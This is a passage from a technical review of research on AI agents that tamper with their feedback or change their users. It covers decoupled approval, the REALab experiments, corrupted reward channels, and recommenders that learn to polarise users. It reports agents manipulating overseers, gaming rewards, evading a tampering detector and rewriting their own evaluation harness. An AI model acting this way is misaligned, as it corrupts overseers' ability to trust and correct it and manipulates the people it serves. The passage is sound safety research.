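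The DR-MDP can express this only in a limited way, because its reward functions evaluate what happens in the world, not changes from one cognitive state to another. Bob can object to being shown conspiracy theories, but he cannot directly say that he would accept a change of mind reached through honest debate and reject the same change if it came from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such "meta-preferences" in future work.

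Criteria for legitimacy are also difficult to apply. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow a change in moral preferences if the later judgements are better formed, but might ignore one if people had stopped considering all the available information. The two can look alike from the judgements alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives instructions for finding distorted values in real chatbot conversations. They require explicit evidence that the AI caused the change, and the signs of distortion include a user who later feels "talked into" a moral position or resents having deferred to the AI. These criteria guard against false alarms, but they would miss Bob, who never regrets his conversion.

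### When influence is the purpose

Some systems are meant to change people. A good tutor changes its students' interests and standards, and a therapy chatbot is supposed to change how its users think. Constrained real-time reward forbids any such change that would not have happened without the system. Optimising initial reward may work against these changes. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

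ParetoUD permits teaching and therapy if people in every reachable state consider them an improvement. This is plausible for a student who wants to learn and is later glad to have done so, but less plausible for Charlie, whose present self might reject the treatment.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable. They cite moral education and addiction treatment as cases where societies deliberately shape preferences. They also consider ParetoUD so conservative that it would often recommend inaction, which they say always satisfies it. Taylor's case shows that inaction doesn't always satisfy ParetoUD. Inaction is always at least as good as itself, but it fails the efficiency condition when some other policy is better in every state.

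Their model separates the person's beliefs from their preferences and divides the preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The agent maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns "inner coherence". If D_coh measures how far the layers of preference conflict at a given step, then

Σₜ γᵗ · D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh,

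where sₜ here includes the person's beliefs, γ reduces the weight of later conflicts and ε_coh is the amount of conflict that the designers tolerate. Another limit, "reflective endorsement", concerns how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events when looking back at the end. Kanwal and Tran also want people's beliefs to stay well grounded and the system's influence to stay bounded.

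Requiring coherence and endorsement would not protect Bob. Once he is a committed conspiracy theorist, his wants, identity and values may fit together better than before, and he endorses what happened. Only the limits on false beliefs and on influence could protect him, and they raise the old questions of which baseline to use and how much change to allow. Kanwal and Tran describe their formulation as a sketch, and the designers would still have to choose each tolerance.

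A system can also hold people back without any incentive to do so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates users whose personal assistants each keep a model M of the user's values V. The assistant updates M gradually at a learning rate λ, while a parameter α controls how strongly its behaviour pulls the user towards M. In a simplified version with no other influences, where M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V at each step and V moves a fraction α of the way towards M, both settle at

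(λV + αM) / (λ + α),

with V and M at their starting values. Suppose a user has just moved from 0 to 1 on some scale of values, and the assistant's model is still at 0. If λ is 0.1 and α is 0.3, the user ends up at 0.25, having lost three quarters of the change. This assistant does not plan or seek approval, and it pulls the user back only because its picture of them is out of date.

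## Controlled experiment: agents that can alter their own feedback, and decoupled approval

An agent whose objective adds up later ratings has a reason to change the person who will send them. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action itself if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer is supposed to take an action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to count later ratings. Under this rule, the invented assistant that can condition its user would help honestly, because the conditioning step annoys the user and the generous ratings that follow don't count.

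This limits the agent to what its overseer can recognise as good. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Training is also difficult because the agent has to learn what the overseer approves of from real ratings, and an action may change its own rating before the agent receives it.

### Why unrestricted corruption makes learning impossible

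Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn when its reward signal may be wrong. They add a corruption function C to the ordinary decision process. If the true reward in state s is Ṙ(s), the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then shows the maximum, so C turns every true reward into 1 there. The robot knows neither C nor the true rewards.

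They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for that environment. Their theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is C_s(1 − x). The two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. Suppose the robot has ten steps to divide between showering and baking, and its sensor shows the hypothetical values below.

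| World | True reward for showering | True reward for baking | Sensor in the shower | Sensor in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Mirror image | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

A robot that bakes for k steps earns k in the original world and 10 − k in the mirror image. The best policy for each world earns 10 there, so the robot's regret is 10 − k in the original and k in the mirror image, and the larger of these is at least 5. More experience doesn't help, because the readings are the same in both worlds.

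Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even when only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. This can happen even if the agent treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 per step in the long run, out of a maximum reward of 1. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no way to check a suspicious reading.

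Their remedy is decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. Stories, demonstrations and careful human evaluations of selected situations can all provide such information. If at most q states corrupt the agent's observations, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state the designers know to be safe, or by observing it from more than 2q states and taking a majority vote. With q = 1, for instance, the agent might observe a reward of 1 for showering while in the shower but a reward of 0 from both the kitchen and the hall, so the majority vote would give 0.

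This argument works for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is. But an overseer can have the same misconception in every room, in which case the majority is also wrong.

### Separating the task from the feedback

In 2020 a group at DeepMind developed a version of decoupling for approval and a simulator to test it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the underlying model, the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, in which each step has three parts.

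1. In state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ and also submits a query Kₜ to the overseer.
2. The overseer gives true feedback Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The world moves to Sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), where c is the corruption function.

A separate reward function r defines the intended task. The experimenters use r to evaluate the agent, but the agent never observes r directly. The agent's designers choose the feedback function δ, which can provide rewards, demonstrations or judgements of proposed actions. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent always asks about the action it takes and δ equals r.

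For a personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define r as the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences from before any manipulation. The corruption function then covers every difference between those preferences and what the user reports. Defining r this way means choosing in advance which of a person's preferences count.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, add a restriction that makes learning possible. They assume "additive query-independent" corruption:

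c(s, k, d) = d + c_s.

The term c_s is a fixed offset for each state s. The agent's action can lead to a state with a large offset, but the offset does not depend on which query the agent submits. The assumption holds if an assistant puts its user in a good mood and the user adds two points to every rating. It fails if the assistant persuades the user that flattery is valuable, because that raises the ratings of flattery more than those of other actions.

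### How independent queries cancel the offset

In ordinary approval training, the agent takes an action a, asks the overseer about that same action and receives δ(s, a) + c_s′, where s′ is the next state. Both terms depend on a, so if an action leads to a large enough offset, training reinforces it even when the overseer disapproves. This happens even though the agent optimises only the current step's feedback, so a short optimisation horizon does not remove the incentive to alter feedback.

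Decoupled approval draws an action a and a query k independently from the agent's policy π. The agent carries out a, but asks about k and learns only about k. In the policy-gradient version, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (δ(s, k) + c_s′) · ∇ log π(k | s).

The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) points in the direction that makes k more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback therefore makes the queried action more likely, in proportion to the feedback. Leaving out α, the average update is the sum of two terms:

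E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′ · ∇ log π(k | s)].

The offset c_s′ depends on the action taken, and the gradient depends on the query. Since the agent draws them independently, the second term equals E[c_s′] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1:

Σ_k π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Only the first term remains, which is the update that uncorrupted approval would give on average. The proof doesn't require the overseer to notice or penalise tampering.

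Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a two-action process. The overseer's approval is 1 for the honest action and 0 for tampering, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent receives.

| Action taken | Feedback if the query is about honesty | Feedback if the query is about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

A coupled agent always asks for feedback on the action it took, so it compares 1 for honesty with 10 for tampering. A decoupled agent encounters all four combinations of action taken and action asked about. If it tampers with probability p, it receives an average of 1 + 10p when it asks about honesty and 10p when it asks about tampering. Honesty therefore scores 1 higher for every value of p.

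The cancellation holds only on average. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of tampering, controls the policy, and p is 0.5. A query about tampering then changes the parameter by half the feedback, and a query about honesty changes it by minus half the feedback, again leaving out α. The four equally likely updates are −0.5, 0, −5.5 and +5. They average −0.25, which makes tampering less likely, but the +5 update is a large step towards tampering. A larger offset increases this noise, so the agent needs more steps to learn. In coupled training, the two equally likely updates are −0.5 and +5, which average +2.25 and make tampering more likely.

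Decoupled approval resembles counterfactual oracles, which receive a reward only when nobody reads their answer. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues noted the close relation when they announced the work. Unlike the oracle design, decoupled approval still trains on feedback from an overseer whom the agent may have influenced, and it relies on that influence being the same for every query.

### A subtler problem in Q-learning

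Independent sampling is not quite enough for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the feedback for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent's policy changes during training, and when it favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to query tampering, even though it draws the action and the query separately. Over training, queries about tampering therefore coincide with the offset more often than queries about honesty do, which raises the estimate for tampering.

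A designer could easily overlook this problem, because at any single moment the action does not influence the query. Uesato and colleagues correct it by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query. They prove that the differences between the estimates then converge to the true differences in approval. In the two-action example, they ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which it favoured the honest action for more than 80% of the steps. Decoupled Q-learning did so in 98 runs with the correction and 15 without it, while coupled Q-learning never did.

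Another test used 1,000 randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states, four actions and offsets larger than the rewards. An agent succeeded if it earned more than 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the approval. The decoupled policy-gradient agent succeeded in all 1,000 processes, while its coupled counterpart succeeded in 35%. All the processes satisfied the assumption of equal offsets, so the test checks the theory only where that assumption holds.

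### When tampering raises only its own rating

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. In the two-action example, suppose that taking the tampering action adds 10 only if the query is also about tampering. Queries about honesty now always bring 1. Queries about tampering bring 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of 10p. Decoupled training reinforces tampering whenever

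10p > 1, or p > 0.1.

The starting policy therefore matters. An agent that tampers 1% of the time at first gets average feedback of 0.1 for tampering and 1 for honesty, so it learns to tamper less. An agent that starts at 50% gets 5 for tampering and 1 for honesty, so it learns to tamper more, which raises the average for tampering further. Decoupling still helps, because a coupled agent would get 10 for tampering and 1 for honesty however rarely it tampered. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee may hold as long as such actions remain improbable enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

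Non-additive corruption can also be fairly harmless. If tampering replaces every rating with 10, honest queries receive an average rating of (1 − p) · 1 + 10p and tampering queries receive 10p. The gap is 1 − p, so training still favours honesty, though only weakly when the agent tampers almost all the time.

When an agent's actions are messages, human overseers can break the assumption in a more basic way, because they have to read a message to judge it. A manipulative message in a query can therefore influence the overseer even if the agent sends something else. If reading the manipulative message adds the 10 points, every query about it returns 10 and every query about the honest message returns 1, so decoupling makes no difference. Decoupling protects better against actions whose effects an overseer can judge from a harmless description, such as moving a file or a block.

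Lasting changes in preferences are a different problem. If an assistant has already persuaded its user that flattery is good, later queries about flattery will get high ratings whatever action the assistant takes, so decoupled training will teach it to flatter. The assistant gains nothing by planning such a change, because it counts only current feedback, but the method doesn't undo a change that happens by accident.

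### Feedback made of movable blocks

REALab is a three-dimensional simulator in which an agent moves around rooms and collects apples. All feedback in REALab passes through "registers", physical objects that the agent can push, carry or throw, whereas ordinary simulators send the reward to the agent through a secure channel.

The usual register represents a number as the distance between two blocks along one axis. To record feedback, the simulator places the "offset" block at the right distance from the original position of the "base" block. The agent then reads the actual distance between the two. If the agent moves the offset block, the feedback changes for only one step, because the simulator repositions that block at the next step. If it moves the base block, every later reading is wrong by a constant amount.

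In the comparison with a personal assistant, each register represents a person who gives feedback, and moving its blocks represents changing that person's preferences or reports. Kumar and colleagues argue that even this crude model can show whether an agent has an incentive to tamper. Changing the function that produces the feedback is equivalent to altering each of its outputs, as long as the agent observes the same numbers either way.

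Uesato and colleagues measure tampering as the difference between the feedback recorded in a register and the feedback the agent reads from it. They count an episode as one with tampering if this difference ever exceeds 10. This measure cannot distinguish an agent that seeks out the blocks from one that bumps into them, so the researchers compare each agent with one that has no reason to tamper.

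### Results in the Unlock Door task

In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

The approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure access to the true rewards. For each query, it estimated how much better or worse the proposed action was than the average action in that state, without accounting for tampering. The table compares the agents after training, with returns measured by the true reward.

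| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning, coupled | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval Q-learning, decoupled without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Approval Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient, coupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

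The standard agent mostly ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The agent with secure feedback gained nothing by moving them, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

Coupled approval alone produced most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. Coupled approval agents, which count only the current step and receive far-sighted judgements, tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, compared with 78% for standard reinforcement learning. They had no reason to detour to a register, so they generally collected apples until their route brought them close to one, threw or carried its blocks for higher feedback, and then returned to the task. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

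Uesato and colleagues trained most agents only twice, with different random seeds, and averaged the results over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates for the approval agents differed by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, so the fall from 18% to 6% is probably real. Returns differed by up to about 1, more than the gap between 13.4 and 13.7, so there is no good evidence that decoupling improved the policy-gradient agent's performance on the task. The standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three seeds, but even a rate 20 points lower would be far above the others.

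When a standard agent was penalised each time a trained detector recognised tampering, it learned to tamper in ways the detector missed.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent has to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. This time the experimenters trained the approval network to avoid tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval agent, coupled or decoupled, tampered in 1% to 3%. Decoupling made little difference to tampering because the network's judgements already discouraged it. Without that training, the approval network often tampered itself, and so did the agents that learned from it. An overseer who approves of the wrong actions can therefore teach tampering even when the feedback is not corrupted.

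The form of feedback also matters. Uesato and colleagues trained other agents to imitate a demonstrator, using a number in the register to indicate the action the demonstrator would take. When these agents could alter their feedback, they earned roughly a quarter to a half of the return they earned with secure feedback. Random movements often shifted the base block, which added a constant offset to the number and made it indicate a different action. The same offset leaves the differences between approval scores unchanged.

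### What the experiment leaves out

The simulated overseer was unusually good because it had already learned to solve the task, and the agent could change its recorded answers but not its opinions. A real overseer would have to foresee the consequences of actions well enough to rate them, including actions the agent never takes. For example, a user rating an email that an assistant sent can see how the recipient replied, but has to imagine the reply when rating an email the assistant might have sent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupling may make approval harder to give for this reason.

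The amount of feedback needed is another obstacle. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, though many stopped improving much earlier. A person giving one judgement per second would need more than three years without a break to give 100 million judgements. Other methods that learn from approval have mastered simple games with less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the amount needed may fall a great deal, but the 2020 experiments measured only what agents do after very long training.

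The blocks also make tampering simpler than it would be with people, but agents could solve the tasks without noticing the registers. In several experiments, Kumar and colleagues had to place the registers closer to the apples because agents otherwise did not explore enough to discover tampering. An assistant that talks to its overseer does not need this extra help, because it must predict the overseer's responses to do its job well and will try many ways of influencing them in ordinary conversation.

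Moving a block mostly shifts feedback by an offset, which is close to the kind of corruption that decoupled approval can handle. Uesato and colleagues say that their assumption does not hold exactly even in REALab, so the results suggest that the method tolerates some violations. The results don't establish how it would perform with an agent that can raise the ratings of one particular action. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test", meaning that a method that fails there is a bad candidate for real use, but one that succeeds may still fail with people.

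### Later tests of the same problem

Researchers have continued to find tampering in small simulated agents. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives agents an extra reward signal, discovered by an automated search, and tests them on the DoorKey task. With this signal, agents solved the task in 20 of 20 runs. When the experimenters added a free action that reset the signal, agents solved it in only 4 of 20, and the average learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. That was lower than the 0.286 for agents with only the task's own reward, though the two groups used different random seeds.

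Experiments have also tested a remedy closer to present-objective scoring. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) have the agent screen its experiences before learning from them. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the agent's expectation, the method trains two temporary copies, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both copies by the agent's present estimate of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. An experience of tampering tends to fail this check, because a copy that learns to tamper does less of what the agent currently values.

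Opryshko and colleagues tested this on four grid worlds, including a version of the rocks and diamonds grid, and on three simulated robots with false sources of reward. Over ten seeds, the screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while unscreened agents exploited the false rewards. The method needs some initial experience free of tampering so that the agent can learn what to value. Most tests used the environment's true dynamics to predict what each copy would do. In a grid where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the experimenters supplied a predictive model without that illusion.

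Screening depends on clean early data and good predictions, while decoupled approval depends on an overseer who can judge hypothetical actions. Opryshko and colleagues compared their screening method with unscreened agents, agents trained on the true reward, and agents that stopped learning early. They did not compare it with decoupled approval, so it is unclear which would do better on the same task.

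Other research studies agents built on language models. Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, to see whether they would then tamper with their reward. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their own harness, the code that surrounds the model and can include its evaluation. Later versions of the agent inherit those changes, so tampering can accumulate. If the altered code added the same amount to every score, decoupled training could still cancel the increase, but code that favoured particular actions would bring back the self-aggrandising case.

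In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested short-horizon training with far-sighted approval on language models, but their agents still have an incentive to manipulate the approver within a single step. Decoupled approval targets that incentive, but neither *MONA* nor the work by Opryshko and colleagues tested it. The 2020 experiments did not include human overseers or agents that could persuade them.

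## Simulation: recommenders that learn to change their users

In REALab, movable blocks represented the people who give feedback. Simulations of recommender systems model people more directly, as sets of interests that change with what the system shows them. These simulations are relevant to a conjecture by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

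A recommender would get more clicks from users whose preferences are easier to predict. Suppose one user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 40% of right-wing ones, and another clicks on 70% and 10%. Their total interest is the same, but a recommender that can predict both users' clicks can get 70 clicks per hundred articles from the second user, by showing only left-wing articles, and only 40 from the first. It would therefore get more clicks if it made the first user's preferences more like the second's.

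Russell also claimed that social media algorithms already do this, with consequences that include a resurgence of fascism. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts the argument in principle but doubts that it describes current systems, because changing people is hard and the gains might be small compared with random noise and the gains from showing people what they already like. It also distinguishes new information from new preferences. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click on more of its videos without wanting anything different.

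### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a system can learn to change its own inputs even when its designers meant to rule this out. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the inputs it receives. A recommender's inputs are its users, and it can change who uses the service or what a given user clicks on. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so prevents the predicted crash.

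Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" if not. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For a recommender that counts only the current click, the incentive to change users can be present but hidden, because the benefit comes later. Designers who don't realise they depend on the incentive staying hidden may reveal it by changing the training method.

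To detect this, they built two "unit tests", small enough that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive that the training reveals. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best guess for both is 0. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes all variation in the other at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error at the next step by the other number's variance, so it lowers the total error if that variance is clearly larger than 0.25.

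The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The experimenters set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure because it means the agent is giving up current reward to improve its future circumstances.

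### How an outer training loop reveals the incentive

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning machine learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimized only for the current step, but large populations often failed the tests. More frequent replacement also made failure more likely.

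The outer loop selects learners by their results, which include the benefits of earlier actions. If a few learners happen to cooperate often, they tend to score better than habitual defectors, so the outer loop copies them more. This happened even when the outer loop selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so its current reward is usually 0, while a habitual defector's is −1/2.

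The experiments tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Without an outer loop, the correlation could still mislead Q-learning, which cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. That result required a contrived start, with an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and a first state that counted as cooperation. Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect. Setting an agent's horizon to one step is therefore not always enough to make it behave myopically.

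### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues' recommendation simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article the user will choose and puts that type at the top. The user then clicks on an article according to their interests.

Two hand-written rules change the users. Their interest in the promoted type of article always rises, which imitates the finding that people more readily believe a claim they have seen before. Each user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the promoted article, so users who get poor recommendations become relatively rare.

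The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps. The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the user base faster, and users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one user type typically dominated.

The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. At low accuracy, the outer loop caused less shift than ordinary training did. This partly supports the objection in the Forum post, since a weak recommender seems to gain more from learning what people already like. It also suggests the objection becomes weaker as recommenders improve.

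The simulation's rules guaranteed that users would change in every run, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop amplified the change. This amplification occurred only when the user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Swapping learners between environments

The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the benefit then goes to the next learner, which competes with it for selection. In the unit tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, although populations of ten with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning run mostly cooperated.

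In the news simulation, it had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies diverge, so the best behaviour in one is no longer the best in another.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds and found that swapping eventually made the drift in users' interests worse. Swapping slowed learning at first, which delayed the drift, but the variety of environments later made the recommenders more accurate. An accurate recommender shows a user the same topics repeatedly, which in this simulation strengthens the user's interest in them.

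Their own remedy has the outer loop score recommenders by how well their choices would have done if users' interests had stayed as they were at the start, or had developed under a harmless policy such as random recommendations. Changing a user's interests no longer improves the score, while earning loyalty through good recommendations still does. This reduced the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The simulator supplied the users' true interests, which a real system would have to estimate with a learned model of its users.

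Some drift remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the side effects it has no incentive to cause are harmless, and in this simulation they were not.

### A recommender that polarises its users

In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, the outer loop did the long-term optimising. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead studied a recommender that plans for long-term reward by design. Their causal influence diagram treats the user's opinions at time t as a hidden variable θₜ. The state Sₜ records past recommendations and clicks, Aₜ is the next recommendation and Rₜ is the reward. Two of the paths from action to reward are

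- Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ, where the user clicks on something they like
- Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁, where the recommendation changes the user's opinions and the changed opinions affect a later click.

Designers want the system to use the first path. The second makes user tampering learnable if influencing opinions really would raise the expected reward.

To find out whether a standard algorithm would exploit it, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated sessions of 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The reward is 1 for each click. The training population has five users, with these initial chances of clicking:

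| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing recommendation, the simulator multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, but no recommendation changes the centrist user. The researchers capped every chance at 75% because users who clicked on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic.

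The agent sees only how often it has recommended each source and how many clicks each has received, so it must infer a user's politics from their behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep neural networks in commercial systems could fail to find it. They evaluated the trained agent over 10,000 sessions with each user.

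With a left-wing user, the agent mostly recommended centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, even though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

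The agent gave the centrist what they already liked, which is the best policy for a user it can't change. This contrast is good evidence that the phase of showing opposing articles was not a general habit or a form of exploration. The same three phases appeared with new users outside the training population, including one who started with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 5% chance for each other source.

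The agent can get more clicks by showing right-wing articles first, even to the strong-left user. Suppose it already knows that it has this user, and that each right-wing article multiplies the user's 40% chance of clicking on left-wing ones by an invented factor of 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles get 0.7 clicks and raise the chance to the 75% cap, so the 23 left-wing articles that follow get 17.25, for a total of about 18.

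The effect can be much weaker and still be worth exploiting. If the factor is p and a session has n recommendations, opening with one right-wing article beats showing only left-wing ones when

p − 1 > 0.75/(n − 1).

Over 30 recommendations, a lasting increase of 2.6% per opposing article is enough to make showing those articles worthwhile. Over 300, about 0.25% is enough. Showing them is never worthwhile if they have no effect or make users less partisan.

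Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the agent with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The alternative earned a similar total reward, yet repeated training consistently led to the polarising policy. They take this to mean that training tends towards the unsafe policy even when a safer one would do nearly as well. But about a third of the alternative's random recommendations to a partisan user come from the opposing side, so it also polarises people by accident, and a recommender that never polarised anyone might earn less reward.

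Under the paper's definition of exploitation, the agent should be compared with the same agent trained with users whose opinions stay fixed. Neither the crude alternative nor the purely random recommender also tested provides that comparison. Still, it is hard to see why an agent trained with such users would spend a quarter of the session on articles it had learned the user would ignore.

### Whether this is reward tampering

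Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as a change to the environment's transition function, not to the reward function, and conclude that several remedies for reward tampering fail against it. The guarantees for direct learning, counterfactual feedback and the foreseeing version of present-objective scoring all assume that the hidden parameters are uninformative, meaning that they don't affect what happens next. A user's opinions do affect what happens next, because they influence clicks, which the state records. Leaving clicks out of the state would satisfy the assumption, but then the agent could not learn how its recommendations affect later reward.

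The ignoring version of present-objective scoring does not need this assumption. For a recommender, it would mean modelling the user's preferences at the start and rewarding the clicks that the model predicts, much as Everitt and colleagues proposed in *Agent Incentives*. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this could work in principle, but they worry that the model would become outdated. For example, a user who developed an interest in politics for their own reasons would keep getting few political articles.

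Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" more broadly, to cover tampering with the reward process, which includes the reward function, the mechanism that collects its data and any way for users to update it. They cite Russell's conjecture as a case where current algorithms would already be tampering with this process, if the conjecture is true and the designers intended to serve useful content.

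That second condition largely settles the disagreement over terms. If the designers want clicks for their own sake, an agent that changes users to get more clicks is doing its task, however objectionable the method. If they use clicks to measure how useful the content is, changing the user makes clicks a worse measure of usefulness, which is close to input tampering. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, and the environment's equations do not determine which description applies.

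The claim about remedies matters more in practice, but it is too strong for counterfactual feedback. Kasirzadeh and Evans are right that a counterfactual reward function offers no protection if the agent applies it to the clicks of a user it has already changed. But a designer can replace those clicks with the ones the user would have made without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues treat counterfactual reward functions as a special case of this approach, and the approach reduced drift in the news simulation. The original guarantee no longer applies, but the idea can still work if the system can predict what an uninfluenced user would do.

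### Does opposing content polarise people?

Simulations with hand-written users can show that an optimiser will find a way to improve its score by changing users if one exists, but not that one exists with real users. The two simulations make opposite assumptions about how users change. Showing a right-wing article to a left-wing user would increase the user's interest in right-wing articles under Krueger and colleagues' rule, but in left-wing articles under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule.

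Kasirzadeh and Evans call their rule a great simplification, but they based it on field research by the sociologist Christopher Bail. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) gave Twitter users an incentive to follow a bot that retweeted influential accounts from the other side. After a month, Republicans had become substantially more conservative. The shift among Democrats was not statistically significant, so even this experiment does not support a rule that applies equally to both sides.

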